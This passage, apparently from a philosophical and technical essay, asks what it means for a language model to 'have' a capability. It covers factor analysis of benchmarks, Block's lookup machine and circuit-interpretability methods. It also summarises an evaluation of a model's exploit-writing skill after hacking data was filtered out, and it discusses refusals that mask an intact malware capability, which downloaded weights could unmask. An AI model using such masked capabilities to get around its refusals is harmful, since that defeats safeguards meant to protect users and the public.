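Two-digit addition would presumably be at the bottom of such a network. One might predict that it correlates strongly with subtraction, less strongly with word problems and hardly at all with knowledge of capital cities. The conditional analysis in the previous section doesn't depend on these relations, only on whether the model reliably adds when it tries to.

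The predictions can fail. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human theory does not predict. Either the tests are poor or the theory's network of relations is wrong, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. Fang and colleagues describe "ability inversion", in which a model does well on tasks that people find advanced but is unreliable at basic ones such as counting, and this is a reason to suspect the network of relations as well.

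Freiesleben allows that the network of relations for models may differ from the human one. He starts from the human theory partly because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. But on his view, anyone who revises the network also changes the meaning of "reasoning".

### Meaning without reference

Borsboom objects that a network of relations gives a term meaning but no reference, because it places the term among other words and measurements without guaranteeing that the term refers to anything real. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers gave the name "Vulcan" to a planet they proposed inside Mercury's orbit to explain oddities in Mercury's motion. The planet did not exist, even though the word had a precise role in a good theory.

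Borsboom also doubts that networks in psychology are rich enough to single out one construct. Freiesleben answers that this is a practical limitation. Researchers struggle to test the same people on dozens of constructs, but they can easily run dozens of benchmarks on the same model, so networks for models can be much denser.

That answers the doubt about singling out a construct better than the doubt about reference. In a dense network, two constructs are less likely to fit the same position, but nothing real may occupy that position. Freiesleben does not deny this. He argues that if a real cause exists, correlations should follow from it, so a good fit with the network is at least a necessary condition for reference. If there is no such cause, a good fit still gives some justification for describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology. The word "reasoning" would then summarise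 a pattern in the scores, and that pattern might not survive a change to the model.

### A factor in five models

Psychologists usually look for constructs in test scores with factor analysis. Its simplest version assumes that a single hidden variable, the factor, lies behind all the scores:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_i f_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is model $j$'s score on test $i$ minus the average score on that test. The factor $f_j$ is the model's position on the hidden variable. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the number of points that one unit of the factor adds on test $i$, and the error $e_{ij}$ covers everything peculiar to that model on that test.

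In this invented example, the average scores are 80% for addition, 70% for subtraction and 50% for word problems, and the loadings are 8, 10 and 12.

| Model | Factor | Addition | Subtraction | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 66 | 49 | 28 |
| B | −1 | 71 | 62 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| D | 1 | 87 | 78 | 54 |
| E | 2 | 98 | 91 | 76 |

For example, Model D's addition score is 80 + 8 × 1 − 1 = 87, where −1 is the error. D scores lower than C on word problems despite its higher factor value, because C's error there is +12 and D's is −8.

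A researcher sees only the last three columns and has to work backwards from how the scores vary together. The covariance of two tests is the average product of the models' deviations from the two means. It is 160 for addition and subtraction, 192 for addition and word problems, and 240 for subtraction and word problems. If the errors are unrelated to the factor and to one another, the variance in addition scores that comes from the factor is

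$$\frac{160 \times 192}{240} = 128$$

The total variance of the addition scores is 130.8, so the factor accounts for about 98 percent of it. The same calculation gives 99 percent for subtraction and 84 percent for word problems.

These high percentages do not show that one ability underlies the three tests. A single factor can usually fit three positively correlated tests, whatever produced the scores. The data can contradict a single-factor model only when there are at least four tests.

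A more basic limitation is that the calculation only compares models with one another. Model E's scores of 98, 91 and 76 have no covariance, so nobody could extract a factor from them alone. If larger networks simply learn more of everything, the five models' scores could rise together even if each model used separate components for addition, subtraction and word problems. The factor would then track size without corresponding to a process inside any of the models.

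Factor analysis can also fail to detect a process that every model shares. If all five models had the same flawless procedure for carrying digits, it would contribute nothing to the differences between them. A factor describes how a population of models varies, so it may not describe a process inside any single model. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to language models, accordingly calls the analogy with human test-takers "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

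If nobody had trained models A to D, there would be no correlations to support the claim that E can add, even though E would be exactly the same. This is awkward for the network view, but a defender can reply that the population of models only fixes what "can add" means, and that E's own scores determine whether it fits that description. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the network view an account of what the phrase means more than an account of the model.

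### What the studies of real models found

Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that there is little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability if scores on one mathematics benchmark correlate no better with another mathematics benchmark than with a geography quiz. A general ability to do well on benchmarks would explain the scores just as well.

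Two published studies found that a single dimension accounts for most of the variance in models' benchmark scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single dimension accounted for 79.4 percent of the total variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

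On the network view, such results favour one broad capability over several distinct ones. But this apparent capability may reflect little more than when the models were released. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor ($R^2 = 0.505$). Newer models have better data, better methods and more training, and these could raise all twelve scores through quite different internal changes.

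The number of capabilities also depends on how a researcher counts them. Zhu asked whether four benchmarks based on professional work and tool use measure anything distinct. A standard rule keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than random data would. Only one factor met this standard, so by that rule the benchmarks did not measure anything distinct.

Zhu then hid one of these benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven explained 77 percent of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81 percent, so the benchmarks contained some structure that the average did not capture. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Zhu notes that *From Benchmarks to Skills* used a more generous rule for counting factors and found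 eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

The factors found can depend even on the scale of the scores. Kearns studied 4,395 open models on 19 sets of reasoning questions. With raw scores, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the question sets shared, and it correlated with model size. Kearns suspected that this factor was partly a stand-in for size, and built a statistical model in which size influences the capabilities, which in turn influence the scores along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor then split into two, which accounted for 41 and 36 percent.

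The split seems to come mostly from the curve. When Kearns used the curve and left size out, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 percent, almost the same as before. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation had the opposite effect, raising the leading factor's share of common variance from 74.5 to 91.8 percent. It is hard to treat a factor as a real attribute of models if it splits or grows when someone rescales the scores.

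Kearns also questions whether language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the set of models changes much faster than any human population.

### Removing the hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Even a strong correlation between two capability scores across models cannot show whether one capability depends on the other inside a single model. Coding and hacking scores might rise together because hacking depends on coding, or because developers train for both. To find out, researchers have to interfere with one capability and measure the effect on the other.

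The Chinese company Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it announced in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data because it planned to let anyone download the model. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company kept the general coding material.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In the test, which Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts per task to exploit the flaw and run code of its choice.

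*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, the released model 81 percent, and the version without the cuts 90.5 percent. The released model's improvement over K3 was therefore about five-sixths of the uncut version's (47.7 points compared with 57.2).

Allowing three attempts may make the effect look smaller than it is. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the single-attempt success rate would have fallen from about 54 to about 43 percent. Still, the released model clearly kept most of the skill, and there are several possible explanations.

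The ability to hack may be linked to the ability to program. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it has much of what it takes to break it, so a model that learned to repair programs from ordinary code may also have learned most of what it needs to break them. On this explanation, the two capabilities are closely related inside the network of a single model.

The skill may also have already been present in K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training. According to Maier, Moonshot removed the material from the later stages of training, so whatever K3 had learned about attacks from its original data could have remained. K3's low score does not rule this out, because further training might have made the model better at using what it already knew.

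Alternatively, the filter may have missed some of the material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models can learn effectively from short passages inside longer documents. A filter that keeps or discards whole documents has to discard a lot of harmless text to remove every such passage.

Finally, the test may depend less on knowledge of hacking than its name implies. The model gets the source code and a hint, so much of the work could be careful reading and debugging. In that case, the score would have stayed high because the test measures programming, even if the model had lost a good deal of what it knew about attacks.

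Moonshot's comparison cannot separate these explanations. The 9.5-point difference suggests that the removed material contributed something that the remaining training did not replace. A stricter experiment would filter the data from the start of training, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* did in trying to remove medical skills while sparing biology. If a model trained that way still hacked well, skills left over from an earlier model could not be the explanation. Researchers would also have to search the remaining data for attack material to determine whether the model was using a skill shared with other tasks or had learned from attack material that the filter missed.

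## The view that a capability is the internal process behind the success

The possible explanations of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score all concern what happens inside one network, such as whether it uses the same components for hacking as for programming. The third view of capabilities holds that a capability is itself a process inside the network. A model can add, on this view, if a process inside it adds and causes its right answers. Borsboom's causal account of measurement requires a real attribute that causes the scores, and the third view identifies that attribute with the internal process.

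Supporters have two arguments. One is that some capability words, such as "reason" and "understand", already refer to a way of producing answers. The other is that a capability is a disposition, a property like fragility that consists in what a thing would do in certain conditions, and that a disposition needs an underlying structure. Both arguments give good reasons to care about the process, but neither shows that the capability is the process.

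### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold a sensible conversation on any subject yet has "the intelligence of a toaster". He used this example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

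Block first repaired the definition. Judges can be gullible, so he replaced their verdict with a requirement that the replies be sensible, whatever the judge types. He also replaced the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because an intelligent person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid has the capacity without the disposition.

The machine meets the repaired definition. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite because the vocabulary is. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought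 of beforehand.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other.

Nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation has 100 of them, which makes

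$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. A defender could add that an intelligent system must avoid searches that grow exponentially, but that condition concerns internal processing, so adding it concedes Block's point. *Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a different objection, which is that the machine's linguistic behaviour, and not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

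A small version of Block's machine is easy to build for addition. A table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers takes about eight kilobytes, at one byte per answer, and few people would say that it works out 23 + 34. But Block grants that his machine has the capacity to reply sensibly, and denies only that it is intelligent. Similarly, the table has the capacity to return the right sums. His argument therefore supports the process view only for capabilities whose names imply a process, which probably include reasoning but not totaling a restaurant bill.

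Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, use a similar contrast to separate two ways of reading a test score. One imaginary program, LOOK-UP, stores measurements of how far an object falls in a given time, and gets 83 percent of the answers right on some test. Another, EQUATION, calculates the distance as

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ the time. Because the formula ignores air resistance, EQUATION gets only 76 percent right. A scientist who thinks that performance constitutes understanding will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Another, who treats performance only as evidence of what is inside, may prefer EQUATION. They agree about the scores and disagree about what "understanding" means.

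However, as Chen and colleagues point out, a tester can tell the two programs apart from their behavior alone, because LOOK-UP has no answer for a time missing from its table, just as the table of two-digit sums has none for longer numbers. Block's argument requires two systems that behave alike on every possible input, which real systems rarely do.

### Clever Hans and GPT-4

In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. When asked for seven times two, he would tap his hoof fourteen times. Investigators tested him with and without a crowd, with and without blinders, and with different questioners. They found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Questioners who knew it gave small unintentional cues, and Hans responded to those.

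In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, the philosopher Grzankowski (2024) uses Hans to argue that it matters how a system completes a task. He acknowledges that the investigators exposed the horse by watching its behaviour under better controls. Hans is therefore more like BERT, whose shortcuts failed on well-chosen sentences, than like Block's machine, which no conversation within its time limit could expose.

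Grzankowski's main target is a 2023 report in which Microsoft researchers concluded from GPT-4's answers to new and varied tasks that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. He has two worries about this inference.

First, **the evidence that validates a test for humans doesn't validate it for a model**. Suppose a child correctly predicts that a person will look for cookies where that person wrongly believes them to be. Psychologists can infer that the child reasoned roughly as an adult would, because evolutionary biology and direct study of brains give them independent evidence that children and adults work in similar ways. They have weaker evidence of this kind for crows and none for language models, which learned from a large part of the internet and run on silicon. Grzankowski allows that a machine could be intelligent, even in an alien way, but argues that passing a test made for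 children doesn't establish it.

The dispute over Centaur illustrates the worry. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that researchers trained further on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. They proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition because it predicts people's choices across so many kinds of experiment. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that the training rewarded agreement with human choices, so that agreement is weak evidence about the model's internal process. They found that, on one standard decision task, other language models fitted human behaviour about as well without that training, given only retrieved information about how the task works.

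Grzankowski's other worry is **mimicry**. Something unintelligent could produce intelligent-looking activity, unless such activity is all there is to intelligence. One could reply that Block's machine follows a script, whereas GPT-4 can handle requests that nobody scripted. Grzankowski answers with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. The octopus responds flexibly without a script, but it doesn't know what "coconut" means.

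According to Grzankowski, the octopus lacks a process that handles signals because of what they mean. He draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea that an internal state represents fruit, for example, if it reliably occurs when fruit is present and the creature came to rely on it for that reason. We can look for such states only by examining the creature's internal workings.

Grzankowski then compares two networks. The first, an early language model called GPT-2 Small, can complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody. Researchers found that it arrives at "Mary" by collecting the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Grzankowski calls this "a dumb process" because it uses no information about grammar or about giving. The second network was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from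 lists of earlier moves. Researchers found a pattern of activations that tracked the state of the board, and when they altered the pattern, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Grzankowski says that if this finding is right, it is a real spark of intelligence.

Both networks give good answers, so his different verdicts depend entirely on the process. But his verdict on GPT-2 Small also depends on an idea of how a competent speaker completes the sentence, for instance by using the fact that people seldom give things to themselves. He offers this as a hypothesis and declines to state necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence. A behavioural test could also reveal part of the difference in process. In "After John and Mary went to the shops, John was thirsty, so his friend gave a bottle of milk to", the right answer is "John", but a system that always drops the repeated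 name would print "Mary".

### Starting from behaviour

Some philosophers think behaviour alone can justify these claims. According to Daniel Dennett, we are justified in attributing a mental state to something if doing so predicts its behaviour well. Someone who agrees has no reason to keep worrying that a model only mimics reasoning once the assumption that it can reason predicts its behaviour in all kinds of situations.

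Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They describe two fallacies that lead people to dismiss such observations. One is to infer from "it predicts the next word" that "it just predicts the next word". By the same reasoning, a hundred-dollar bill would be just dyed linen and cotton, but it is also valuable. The other is to treat mistakes as proof that a model has no mind, although children make bizarre mistakes and nobody doubts that they have minds. Cappelen and Dever also hold that research on internal mechanisms cannot help discover a model's mental states.

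The point about "just" limits Grzankowski's argument about a "dumb process". Simple steps don't show that the whole is unintelligent, since single nerve cells do nothing very clever either. His argument works only if GPT-2 Small combines its steps in the wrong way, as he claims it does. However, the point doesn't answer Block's example of the machine. Anyone talking to the machine would also observe that it understands the question, and would need a reason to withdraw that observation after learning about the list.

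Grzankowski has since moved towards the behavioural side. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), he and three colleagues argue that everyday practice gives us a default reason to attribute undemanding states, such as knowledge and belief, to language models. Further evidence can defeat this reason. In one of their examples, a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on tests from other teachers, so the tutor should doubt that she understands arithmetic. A single failure is weaker evidence. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. Grzankowski and his colleagues compare this to a limit of perception.

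In 2024 he wanted internal evidence before attributing intelligence, but in 2025 he accepted provisionally attributing less demanding states as a starting point for inquiry. What researchers find inside can still count for or against that attribution.

Block's machine can also serve as an empirical hypothesis about current models. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) suggest starting from the assumption that a language model only retrieves stored answers, then looking for evidence against it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), they report such evidence: models produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. They add that a subtler sceptic could say that models succeed only on tasks close to their training examples. Such a model might handle familiar kinds of sums but fail on unfamiliar ones,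 which would place it between a table of stored sums and a procedure that works for every sum.

### Whether the process must be human

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that the process behind a capability need not be the one humans use. They call the requirement that it must be "mechanistic chauvinism". Their example is a model that learns a general algorithm for addition that differs from the human one. They hold that this model is competent at addition and might even add better than people do. They also warn against defining a competence in terms of its physical implementation. If reasoning required nerve cells by definition, whether a model reasons would no longer be an empirical question.

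A related bias is to compare models with an idealised human. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of demanding near-perfect grammar from a network while excusing people's slips as performance errors.

Block had already tried to avoid chauvinism. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information very differently, and says it would be crude to deny that they are intelligent. Psychologism excludes at least his machine's kind of process but leaves others open. Grzankowski likewise refuses to count a difference from humans against a model. Da Pelo and colleagues are more vulnerable to the charge, because they deny that systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, are "cognitive" in their structural sense, on the grounds that these systems don't explain how people plan and decide. That standard suits Centaur, which its developers offered as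 a model of human cognition, but it would be wrong for deciding whether AlphaGo can plan.

Millière and Rathkopf agree with Block that a giant table of sums is not competent at addition. Their reason is that the table could not handle new cases, so they care about the internal process because of how widely it works. On this milder position, an internal process is evidence of success on questions nobody has asked yet. Someone who defines a capability as reliable success could fully accept this position.

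### The dormitive virtue

The second argument begins with a joke about explanation in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium puts people to sleep, and they applaud when he answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep.

"The model answered 57 because it can add" has the same weakness. It leaves out how the model gets from 23 and 34 to 57, why it gets some sums wrong, and what would make it stop adding. It does rule out luck and an instruction to output 57, just as the doctor's answer rules out a heavy dinner as the cause of the patient's sleepiness.

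Gilbert Ryle thought this was no defect in statements about dispositions. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued that to call a glass brittle is to license inferences, such as the inference that it will shatter if someone hits it, and not to report a hidden state of the glass. Block sums up Ryle's position as the view that brittleness is merely the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking. To define a capability as reliable success is to treat it much as Ryle treated brittleness.

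The Australian philosopher David Armstrong asked what makes the inferences correct. If it is true that an unstretched rubber band would stretch when pulled, something about the band as it is now must make it true. Armstrong concluded in 1968 that a disposition is a state of the object, which for rubber is a certain molecular structure. By the same reasoning, if an idle model would answer 57, something about the idle model must make that true.

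In *Three Theses about Dispositions* (1982), Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson accepted that every disposition has a causal basis, a property of the object that combines with the triggering event to produce the result. If a knock breaks one glass and not another, the glasses must differ in some way. But they denied that the disposition is identical with its basis. Different kinds of bonding can make things fragile, so fragility cannot be identical with any one of them.

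Jennifer McKitrick has questioned even the shared claim that a disposition must have a separate basis. She argued in 2003 that bare dispositions, which have no such basis, are at least possible, and that the usual arguments against them fail. The best candidates come from fundamental physics. An electron's charge seems to consist in how the electron attracts and repels other things, and physicists know of no smaller parts that account for it. A neural network is a much less promising candidate, because its behaviour has an obvious basis in its weights.

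### Explaining a capacity by simpler ones

Explaining a capacity takes more than identifying its basis. According to Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), a researcher explains a complex capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones and showing how exercising them in an organised way amounts to exercising the complex one. For example, an assembly line can make a product that none of its workers could make alone, because each worker does one simple task and the product passes between them in the right order.

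Addition on paper is a good example. To add 27 + 34, a child needs to:

1. recall sums of single digits, here 7 + 4 = 11 and 2 + 3 = 5;
2. write down the last digit of the first sum, which is 1;
3. carry the other 1 and add it to the 5, which gives 61.

An analysis explains a capacity through steps that are each easier than the capacity itself. According to Cummins, an analysis is more interesting when its parts are simpler, differ more in kind from the whole, and are organised in a more complicated way. An explanation of addition that appealed to an inner adder would therefore interest him little. Block makes a similar point about psychology. He argues that analysis should end in steps as mechanical as a computer's basic operations, because these don't presuppose intelligence.

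The example also shows that calculating can involve looking things up. The child has memorised a table of 100 single-digit sums. She differs from the table of 8,100 sums in that she reuses her small table and a rule for carrying to add numbers of any length.

In a later paper (2000), Cummins argued that capacities are the main things psychology has to explain. He compared two machines that multiply. One works digit by digit, as children learn to do at school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. The second takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, but the first doesn't. Both can multiply, and the difference in timing is a side effect of how each one does it. Psychologists can use side effects like this to investigate a process from outside.

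Cummins supports the search for mechanisms, but not the claim that a capability is a mechanism. In his scheme, the organised process explains the capacity. His two machines have the same capacity but different processes. Explaining a model's addition as a rough estimate of the sum combined with its last digit would fit this scheme well, because estimating a size and finding a last digit are both simpler than adding.

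### Masked capabilities

The process view does best where behaviour doesn't match ability. A glass wrapped in thick packing is still fragile, although it will survive a fall. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. In 1994 C. B. Martin described the reverse problem. He imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live the moment a conductor touches it, so current would flow in a test even though the wire is dead until then. How something would behave in a test therefore doesn't settle whether it has the disposition. To decide such cases, one has to know about the packing and the device.

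Two models trained to refuse all requests for malware could give exactly the same refusals. In one, the process that would write the malware is intact, but another component diverts the output into a refusal. In the other, training has broken up the process itself. The first model is like the wrapped glass, and the second is like toughened glass. The conditional analysis did not clearly settle whether a model that never tries has a capability. If capabilities are internal processes, the first model has the capability and the second lacks it.

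Block's distinction between dispositions and capacities gives this a more exact form. A disposition is a set of statements that connect inputs to outputs:

$$\text{if input } i \text{, then output } o$$

A capacity also depends on an internal state:

$$\text{if internal state } s \text{ and input } i \text{, then output } o$$

For the first model, $s$ is the state in which the diverting component is inactive. But the definition needs a limit on $s$, because someone who could set the internal state freely could put the malware there, and then every model would have the capacity. An intervention that only removes an influence is better evidence of a masked capability than one that adds information.

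The comparison with the glass is also imperfect because the packing is outside the glass, while training puts the refusal into the model's own weights. Philosophers disagree about whether an object's intrinsic properties can mask its dispositions. Randolph Clarke has argued that they can, and Sungho Choi that they cannot. If Choi is right, the refusing model has lost the disposition, though it keeps most of the machinery for it. Whether that machinery is intact would still matter to a regulator if people can download the weights and change them.

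Millière and Rathkopf describe a real network with something like an internal mask. In 2022 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied transformers they had trained on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of a sum. A network first memorised the answers to its training examples and later formed a general procedure. For a while, the memorised answers interfered with the procedure, and the network still did poorly on new sums. Its scores reached their full level only after further training removed the memorised answers.

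During that interval, the network contained a working procedure for addition but did not reliably add correctly. A better prompt would hardly have helped, because the network's only task was to complete sums. The network could already add if a capability is an internal process, but not if it is reliable success. The internal-process definition is more useful to someone who wants to know what a little more training will do, while the reliable-success definition is more useful to someone who needs correct sums now.

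### The weights are always a basis

Philosophers could argue about whether fragility has a basis because nobody can see the bonds in a glass, whereas the basis of a neural network's behaviour is stored in a file, as its weights. The weights and the network's design together determine the score of every token for any prompt, and the probability of each token if the software chooses tokens at random. The model can do what it does because of its weights, whether or not anyone has found the circuit responsible.

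This makes it too easy to satisfy the demand for a basis. The same eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B underlie both its addition and its French. "It can add because of its weights" is true, and it is more informative than appealing to a dormitive virtue, since anyone with the weights can predict every answer by running the model. But it doesn't distinguish one capability from another, or show which changes to the network would affect addition without affecting French.

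We may still lack a shorter description of the process. At 16 bits per weight, the file takes up about 16 gigabytes. The model's answers are easier to describe briefly. A complete list of its answers to the 8,100 sums needs only about eight kilobytes, and if it always adds correctly, "it returns $x + y$" is enough. These descriptions cover only what the model does, while the weights fully specify how it does it, but at a length nobody can follow. A circuit explanation is meant to describe the process accurately and briefly enough to understand.

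Such a description might not exist. Training adjusts weights to reduce errors, and nothing guarantees that the result divides into parts with separate functions. Suppose a model answers all 8,100 sums correctly, but no account of how it does so is much shorter than the weights. It would still be true that the model reliably returns the right sums, and a shorter description would be needed only to explain how. Similarly, people knew that glass was fragile long before anyone knew about chemical bonds.

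A claim about the process, such as "the model estimates the size of the sum, finds its last digit and combines the two", is a short description that is true only if it fits what the weights do. It can be true before anyone discovers it. But if no such description fitted, the claim would be false, however many sums the model got right.

The claim "It calculates the answer and doesn't look it up" is harder to judge. It names no particular algorithm, but it implies that the process belongs to one broad family and not another. If the process had no description except the weights, there might be no fact about which family it belonged to. A short description would not show that the network calculates, either. Block's machine, his example of a process without intelligence, looks up its answers in a list, and a few sentences can describe how it works apart from the list's contents.

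### One capability, several processes

People, pocket calculators and language models can all add two-digit numbers. Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if different physical systems can have it in different ways. Hilary Putnam used the idea in the 1960s to argue that mental states are not identical with brain states, and Prior, Pargetter and Jackson made a similar argument about fragility.

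The argument is a serious problem for anyone who says that a capability is the process behind the success. If "can add" named Llama's process, a pocket calculator, which works differently, could not add. A defender could reply, as Armstrong might, that adding is one process in Llama and another in a calculator. But then something they share must make "both can add" true, and the obvious candidate is that both return the right sums. This brings back the first view, at least as an account of what "can add" means.

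It doesn't follow that researchers can ignore the process. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) accept that psychological states are not identical with any particular physical states, but they reject another conclusion that people often draw with it, that researchers can study minds without studying brains or networks.

Their example is chess. People can play it with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so shape and material don't make something a pawn. But someone working out the rules by watching could learn a good deal from the look of the wooden pieces. Those in the front row are all the same size and shape, which suggests that they move in the same way. This clue is useful even though someone watching a game with coconuts wouldn't have it.

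McGrath and Russin add that physical details seem irrelevant to chess only because we already know its rules. Similarly, everyone agrees on the right answers in addition, so a circuit can show how a model reaches them but cannot change anyone's idea of addition. Reasoning has no such agreed rules, and what researchers find inside a network could change their account of what reasoning involves.

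## How a behaviour is turned into a circuit explanation

A researcher who wants to know how a network adds starts with the same material as a tester, a set of questions and the network's answers, and then looks for the parts that produce the answers. The work usually takes five steps, often repeated:

1. Fix the behaviour and the inputs that call for it.
2. Locate the components that matter for it.
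3. Propose what each of them computes.
4. Intervene on the components and check that the output changes as the proposal implies.
5. Predict what the network will do on inputs that played no part in the search.

### Finding the parts

The first step is to define the capability in a measurable way, as for a benchmark. Barez and colleagues note that people searching for the circuit behind a capability define it as a dataset of queries, and count the circuit as a success if it recovers the model's performance on them. If the dataset contained only sums like 23 + 34, which involve no carrying, the circuit might lack whatever the model uses for 27 + 34.

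The researcher also needs a measure of success, $m$, that is finer than right or wrong. A common choice is the score the network gives the right token minus the score it gives a particular wrong one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses pairs of inputs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and $m$ compares the scores of "are", which is correct after "The parents", and "is". For addition, the pair could be 23 + 34 and 23 + 35, and $m$ could be the score of 57 minus the score of 58.

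Researchers find the components that matter by changing their activations and checking how the output changes. **Ablation** removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. The average is often safer, because zero may be a value the component never normally takes. **Patching** replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 23 + 34 but copies in one component's activation from 23 + 35. If that component carries the last digit of the sum, the answer should move from 57 towards 58. Ablation would show only that the component matters, whereas patching also shows what information it carries.

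Large models have too many components to test one by one. Researchers therefore estimate every component's effect at once from gradients, which measure how fast $m$ changes with each activation, and keep the components with the largest estimates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used a method of this kind and found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. However, the researchers ablated only neurons, so the attention components still worked as usual.

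### Testing what the parts compute

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned the third and fourth steps into a formal test. They illustrate it with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = x + y$, stores $S$ at some location $L$, and then adds $z$.

Given (1, 2, 3), both the algorithm and the network return 6. Now the researcher sets $S$ in the algorithm to the value it has for (4, 5, 6), which is 9, and the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. If $L$ really holds $S$, copying the activation at $L$ from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should make the network return 12 as well. In symbols, the test is

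$$N_{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = A_{S \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

where $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, $a$ the original input and $a'$ the input that supplies the new value. There are a thousand possible inputs and so a million pairs. If the equation holds for all of them, and a matching test for $z$ succeeds, the algorithm is a **causal abstraction** of the network: interventions on the algorithm and on the matching parts of the network have matching effects.

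A single pair of inputs would be weak evidence that $L$ holds $x + y$. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the network would also return 12 if $L$ held $x + z$ or $y + z$. With (4, 6, 9) as the second input, the network would return 13 if $L$ held $x + y$, 15 if it held $x + z$, and 16 if it held $y + z$. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats the three partial sums as separate states that GPT-2 Small might be in at a given layer, along with the states before and after it has summed all three numbers.

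Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, measures how well the algorithm approximates the network by the share of swaps on which they agree.

Only an intervention can show that the network uses the information about $x + y$ at $L$. It would be easier to train a small program, called a probe, to read $x + y$ off the activations there, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Geiger and colleagues constructed a simple network in which a probe can read information that has no effect on the output.

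### The faithfulness score

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they usually ask how much of the behaviour remains when they ablate everything else. The faithfulness score is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(G)$ is the value of the measure for the full network, and $m(C)$ is its value with only the circuit $C$ intact. The baseline $m(\varnothing)$ is its value with every component under study ablated.

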